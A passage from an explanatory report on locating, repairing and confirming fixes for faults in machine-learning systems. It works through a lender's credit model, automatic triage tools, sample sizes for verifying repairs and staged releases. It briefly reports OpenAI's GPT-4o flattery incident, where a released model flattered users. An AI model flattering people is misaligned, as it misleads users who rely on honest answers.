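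In groups of ten incidents with the same general type of cause, users gave an average of about five to eight distinct kinds of description. Similar errors could also have different causes. One user reported a GPU error that went away after a reboot and then came back. It looked like defective hardware, but the cause was incompatible driver versions in the user's software and on the machine.

TSGuard improves on this by running checks. It looks for similar past incidents, suggests a cause and tests for it. If the test finds nothing, it works through a tree of 97 detailed causes, starting with the most likely branches. It scored 0.854 on a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both missed causes and wrong suggestions. The accuracy figures above can't be used to compare it directly with the best system without such checks, but it scored about 0.2 higher than the system that used past incidents on the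 same scale.

When a language model received the results of every available test at once, small, harmless variations misled it. Testing the most likely causes one at a time was more accurate and took an average of 304 seconds instead of 830.

TSGuard did much worse on incidents that users caused, because the error messages came from the infrastructure. A lender that rents its model could have the same problem when its own faulty request triggers an error from the provider. Yang and colleagues plan to let TSGuard report that the infrastructure is healthy, so users would at least know to look elsewhere.

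Their incidents were mostly machine or software failures with error messages and logs. Faults that only make a model less accurate are probably harder to assign, so the high scores for ordinary cloud incidents are not good evidence that automatic triage would work for these faults. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.2, on public incident reports from companies such as Google and Atlassian. Those reports include a written summary of the incident, which usually contains much more information than a first complaint.

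### A ticket template

A good ticket gives the next person or program more than the symptom. Chen and colleagues describe a ticket that a monitor opened when more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour. It listed the service and region, linked to a troubleshooting guide and included a count of each type of error. Of the 82 errors, 52 were failed calls to a second service, but the cause was an expired secret key, which appeared in only six. Someone who had copied only the most common error into the ticket would have sent it to the wrong team.

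People's reports often lack such details, so *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents ask the user for whatever is missing and try to reproduce the failure before anyone assigns the issue.

The lender's ticket could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | About 40% of applicants approved |
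| Actual behaviour | 22% approved since Monday at 9:00 |
| Affected slice | Online applications; branch applications look normal |
| Examples | Five application numbers, with no names or bank statements |
| Last time it worked | Sunday at 18:00 |
| What was running | Versions of the model, feature code and libraries; approval threshold; server type |
| Changes since then | New file format from the credit bureau |
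| Tests and results | Last week's saved applications get the same decisions as before |
| Harm and mitigation | About 60 extra refusals a day; loan officers are reviewing them |
| Suspected location | This week's input data, about 70% likely |
| Next check and owner | Data engineer compares the bureau's file with its source by 15:00 |
| When to transfer it | If the records match, send the results to the ML expert |
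| Access to personal data | Data engineer only, logged |
| Confirmed location | Blank until someone has confirmed the repair |

The customer or support team can fill in only the first few fields, and the on-call engineer should complete the rest. Over time, the lender can compare the suspected and confirmed locations to see how often its triage is right, and use the confirmed locations to improve the probabilities it relies on when deciding whom to call first.

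The transfer condition prevents a common waste of time. Without it, a data engineer can return a ticket marked "not a data problem", and the next person won't know whether the engineer did a full comparison or took a quick look at a dashboard.

### Three specialists or fewer

None of the above studies of incidents, interviews or automatic triage directly tested whether diagnosis needs all three kinds of specialist. To do so, researchers would have to give the same faults to teams with and without each kind and compare the results. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues coded, 64.4% were infrastructure, configuration or operator faults, which supports having someone with operations skills. Another 21.5% were code bugs, which an ordinary software engineer might diagnose. But the categories only record what caused each incident, not who found the cause.

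Differences in access and knowledge are a better reason to involve several people than differences in job title. An engineer with access to the whole pipeline may not need help with a missing column, but three specialists may still fail to diagnose the yarn shop's problem if nobody asks about stock.

AI agents can change whom to call by making some checks faster. If an agent cut the 24-hour model check to two hours, that check would move ahead of the data check, and the average total time would fall from 7.8 hours to 3.2. An agent with access to every team's logs could also do the first checks without transferring the issue between teams, although the lender would have to restrict and log the agent's access to applicants' data, as it would an engineer's.

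Some AI tools for incident response are already on sale. The agent in Microsoft's *Incident response* acknowledges an alert and starts querying monitoring tools within seconds. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* reports a personal impression that companies are still evaluating such operations tools but have already adopted AI coding tools.

Agents still depend on specialists to prepare the checks. In TSGuard, experts chose the tests for each cause. When Yang and colleagues removed one complicated cause from TSGuard's tree, accuracy on those incidents fell from 42.5% to zero. The system used GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so a current model might diagnose more of these incidents without that part of the tree.

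TSGuard also failed to solve 28 of the 208 test incidents in a single run. People had taken a median of about 123 hours to mitigate those 28, compared with 52.5 hours for all incidents. If agents take over the routine cases, the tickets that still reach specialists will be harder on average, so specialists may spend more time per ticket even if triage hasn't become worse.

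## Repairing the fault and confirming the repair

Suppose the data engineer confirms that the credit bureau's new file format broke the lender's import script, causing many incomes to arrive as zeros. The lender can stop most of the harm within an hour by having loan officers review every refusal. Correcting the script takes a day or two. After that, the lender has to reload the damaged records, reconsider everyone it has wrongly refused since Monday, and check that the corrected script works.

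### Quick actions and lasting repairs

The times below are rough estimates for a small lender. A company that trains large language models may need months to retrain one.

| Location | Quick action | Lasting repair | Time for each | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data delivery | Have loan officers review refusals | Correct the import and reload the affected days | An hour; days | Head of lending; data engineering lead |
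| Labels | Go back to the model trained before the bad labels | Relabel and retrain | An hour; weeks | ML lead, with a loan officer for the labels |
| Feature code | Roll back the code | Have training and live requests use the same function | Minutes; days | Data engineering lead and ML lead |
| Architecture, loss or hyperparameters | Load the previous model | Change the design or setting and retrain | Minutes; days to weeks | ML lead, and head of lending if the loss function changes |
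| Training machines or libraries | Load the previous model | Replace the machine or library and retrain from a sound checkpoint | Minutes; days | Operations lead and ML lead |
| Serving system | Reroute traffic or roll back the release | Correct the code and release it to every server | Minutes to a day; days to weeks | On-call engineer; operations lead |
| Prompt, threshold or default | Restore the old value | Choose a new value with broader tests | Minutes; days | Whoever manages the product |

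An on-call engineer should be free to restore an earlier version without asking, because someone has already approved it. Lowering the approval threshold to bring approvals back up would be just as quick, but nobody has tested the current version with a lower threshold and the lender could lose money, so the head of lending should make that decision.

In large systems, even the quick action can take a day or more to complete. During the flattery incident, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions in one night but took about 24 hours to complete the full rollback, to avoid causing new problems. Anthropic began releasing its routing fix on September 4, 2025, and finished releasing it to its own platforms and Vertex AI on September 16. The release on Bedrock was still under way after that. Closing the ticket on September 4 would have been too early, because some customers could still reach the wrong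 servers.

Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, but code changes mitigated only 7.6%, because a code change takes longer to write, test and release. In another 19.7%, the system recovered without intervention. A failure that stops soon after someone changes a setting may therefore have stopped for another reason.

### What developers change

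Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, examined how developers resolved 100 closed issues. They drew 25 at random from each of four open-source projects: TensorFlow, the model-building library scikit-learn, MLflow (which keeps records of training runs and models) and AutoGPT, an agent built on language models. They classed 64 issues as AI/ML, 18 as ordinary software and 18 as hybrid. Of the 64 AI/ML issues, 28 (44%) needed changes outside production code:

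| What developers changed | Issues |
|---|---|
| Runtime, container or build configuration | 10 |
| Dependencies, such as GPU libraries | 7 |
| Prompts | 5 |
| Training data | 3 |
| Hyperparameters | 3 |

Only about 3 of the 18 ordinary issues and 4 of the 18 hybrid ones needed such changes. The sample is so small that, even if the 64 AI/ML issues had been drawn at random from all such issues, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 56%. The sample also includes requests for new features, and three of the four projects are tools for building or managing models. It is therefore weak evidence about repairs to a live credit model.

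Adnan and colleagues argue that machine learning needs its own frameworks for resolving issues, which would track data, prompts and models alongside code and allow repeated experiments. Their counts offer mixed support for this. Configuration and dependencies, which account for 17 of the 28 issues, also need repair in ordinary software. Only 11 of the 64 AI/ML issues (17%) required a change to prompts, data or hyperparameters. Of the 988 passages the researchers coded, 41 described activities specific to machine learning, such as retraining a model. The most common of these activities, monitoring a model's performance, occurred in 22 issues. The researchers report this as 27% of issues, but that is its share of the 82 AI/ML and hybrid issues. Its share of all 100 issues is 22%.

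McGlohon takes nearly the opposite view, that machine learning is "just another limited-observability system" and most of the usual principles apply. In the talk, McGlohon advises engineers to try changes in a staging environment (a test copy of the live system), check each new model on labelled data before it goes live, and make rollback easy. But McGlohon also tells engineers to account for what is particular to their system, and Adnan and colleagues describe their frameworks as extensions of existing ones, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

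One process with a few additions makes more sense for the lender than two. The lender can use the same tickets, on-call rota and rollback procedure for every fault, and add statistical tests and a record of data and model versions. If it had a separate process for machine-learning faults, the staff doing triage would have to decide whether a fault involved machine learning before anyone had located it.

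### Why one passing test is not enough

If a system gives a bad answer in 20% of runs, a single run after a useless repair still has an 80% chance of giving a good one. It takes 14 runs for the chance that a useless repair passes them all to fall below 5%. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents, therefore replaces the question of whether a test passed with whether it passes "with sufficient probability". In one TensorFlow issue studied by Adnan and colleagues, repeated runs gave inconsistent results, so developers struggled to tell whether a patch had improved accuracy.

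Small changes in accuracy are harder to confirm. Suppose a bad line in the prompt lowered the accuracy of the lender's assistant from 80% to 77%, and an engineer has removed the line. The lender needs about 2,900 questions per arm for an 80% chance of confirming the recovery, by the sample-size formula used earlier for detecting a drop. With 100 questions per arm, the repaired version would often score lower than the faulty one by chance.

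A paired comparison, which gives both versions the same questions, costs much less. Suppose the repair corrects 5% of the answers and spoils 2%:

n = 7.84 × (0.07 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 602

About 600 questions are enough if each version answers every question once. More are needed if the versions disagree more often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that pairing typically about halves the variance, in which case this test would need roughly 1,500 questions. Two versions that differ by one line of a prompt should agree more often than two unrelated models.

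Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analysis treats their scores as separate samples, according to Wang. The threshold falls to 8 points if the analysis pairs the scores, and to 2 to 4 points if it also averages many answers to each problem.

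However, repeated answers can't make up for too few questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that, under plausible assumptions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one on a 198-question test lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference only from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

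Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. If the lender writes ten questions about each of 60 applicants, those 600 questions are not independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates how many questions a comparison needs and can correct for grouping and for multiple comparisons.

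The test itself may also be at fault. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes comparing a model with itself, which should show no difference, and the method it builds on also used changes with known effects. The lender can make both checks by running the test twice on the repaired version and once on the faulty one. If the faulty version passes, the test can't confirm the repair.

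It is better to judge the repair against a margin set in advance, such as one percentage point, than to check only for a significant difference from the version before the fault. A small enough test would find no significant difference between almost any two versions, so finding none does not prove a full recovery. Suppose the two versions score the same but disagree on 4% of questions. With 600 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores is about ±1.6 points, which is too wide for a one-point margin. The lender would need about 1,500 questions to narrow it to ±1.

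### When the repair involves retraining

Retraining adds another source of chance. Suppose an ML expert corrects the learning rate and expects accuracy to rise by half a point, while runs with identical settings vary with a standard deviation of half a point:

n = 7.84 × (0.5² + 0.5²) / 0.5² ≈ 16

The comparison requires 16 training runs with each learning rate, or 32 in all. Detecting a gain of one point would require about four runs with each, or slightly more because so few runs give a poor estimate of the variation.

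The lender doesn't always need repeated training runs. It can decide whether to release a particular saved model by testing that model on enough questions. But it needs repeated runs to show that the new learning rate is better in general, and therefore that next month's retraining will probably also turn out well.

Training runs vary more in some systems than in others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, and the scores varied about twice as much as the sampling error of their 1,000-question test. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their evaluation to resolve. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that changing only the seed could shift an image classifier's accuracy by more than a percentage point, but most of that difference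 was luck with the test images. In one experiment, the run that did best on one half of the test set was no better than average on the other half. If a team keeps retraining until one run passes, that run therefore probably passed by luck, and the fault may still be there.

Pairing training runs by random seed helps less than pairing results by question. The models trained with the old and new learning rates can share a test set, but Wang notes that fixing the random seed works only for exactly the same model, so giving both runs the same seed may not remove much noise. For models too large to train repeatedly, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from how much the score varies across the last few checkpoints of a single run.

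### Repairs that cause other faults

A repair can raise average accuracy and still break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates to small open language models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, yet on HumanEval each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old one had solved, always at least 8% of them. No measure of the models' confidence or of how much they had changed reliably predicted which answers would break. These updates were larger than most repairs, and each model answered each problem only once, but a retrained model could lose correct answers in the same way.

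The lender therefore needs regression tests, which are saved cases that it reruns after every change. They should include the applications listed in the ticket and a sample of applications that the system handled correctly before. If the fault was the missing scaling described earlier, one test should check that a rating of 60 reaches the model as 1 and produces a score of 0.55. This test takes a fraction of a second, and its result doesn't depend on chance. Passing it shows directly that the fault is gone, but the lender needs the statistical comparison to see whether answers have recovered.

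Two correct repairs can also combine into a new fault. Suppose an ML expert notices that live ratings arrive unscaled and retrains the model on raw ratings, so that the model now computes s = 0.12x − 7. A rating of 60 again gives a 55% chance of repaying. Meanwhile, a data engineer restores the scaling in the live code. The new model then receives 1 instead of 60, computes s = −6.88 and gives the applicant a 0.1% chance of repaying. The lender now refuses nearly all applicants, having approved most of them before the repairs.

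To prevent this, the lender should give each tested combination of training data, feature code, model, threshold and prompt one version number, and release or roll back the combination as a whole. Adnan and colleagues note that tools such as MLflow and DVC (which tracks versions of datasets) already record some of this, but are only loosely connected to the systems where teams handle issues.

Some repairs make a system worse even after the later models are retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied software that estimates depth from two camera images and passes the result to models that detect cars and pedestrians. Changing the loss function reduced the depth model's error from 1.28 to 1.21. But after the detectors were retrained, average precision fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for one car detector and from 34.4 to 27.6 for one pedestrian detector. The new depth model was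 better at short distances but worse at long ones, where most of the cars were. The results have no error bars, so the small drop for cars is less certain than the larger one for pedestrians.

Wu and colleagues also show that two models' errors can cancel out, so correcting only one makes the final answer worse. At the lender, this could happen if the feature code overstated every income by 10% and someone had raised the approval threshold to compensate. Correcting the incomes would then leave the threshold too strict.

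A repair can also uncover an old fault, as when Anthropic removed a workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. The lasting repair was an exact search for the most likely tokens, which ran slightly slower. Anthropic warned that this could slightly change which tokens were eligible, so some customers might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

### Releasing the repair in stages

A staged release starts with a small share of traffic and widens if nothing goes wrong. After its 2026 faults, Anthropic decided to add "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less capable, so that the change runs for a while before wider release. It also now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

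A small release can confirm a large effect much sooner than a small one. According to the lender's ticket, approvals fell from 40% to 22%, with about 60 extra refusals a day, which implies roughly 330 applications a day. Confirming a recovery from 22% to 40% takes about 100 applications per arm, or three days if a tenth of applications go through the repaired system. Confirming a rise in accuracy from 77% to 80% would take nearly three months of applications, followed by a long wait to see who repays, so the lender has to test the repaired system's accuracy on past loans with known outcomes.

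A normal approval rate also doesn't prove that the right people are getting loans, because lowering the threshold could restore that rate without fixing the fault. The lender should replay saved applications from before the fault and investigate any decision that changes.

### Who closes the issue

Adnan and colleagues found verification in only 53% of their closed issues. Some of the rest were feature requests, and developers may have tested others without writing it down, but a closed ticket is clearly not proof of a confirmed repair. The lender could require the following before it closes one:

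| Condition | Evidence | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The repair is running everywhere | Version number from every server | Operations engineer |
| The fault is gone | The test that located it fails on the old version and passes on the new one | The specialist, checked by a colleague |
| Answers have recovered | A paired comparison, within a margin set in advance | ML expert |
| Nothing else has broken | Regression tests, including results by slice | The teams that use the output |
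| Past errors are corrected | New decisions for people wrongly refused | Head of lending |
| Temporary measures are over | Each one removed, or kept with an owner and a review date | On-call lead |

The head of lending should close the issue, because that person is accountable for the harm and did not make the repair. They must also be able to refuse to close it, even when the numbers look good. OpenAI released its flattering model despite some expert testers' doubts, and later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

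Sometimes nobody can confirm the fault, as happened with Anthropic's compiler bug in Sonnet 4. The lender should then mark the ticket as mitigated, leave the confirmed location blank and keep the failing examples, so that whoever gets the next similar complaint can start from them.
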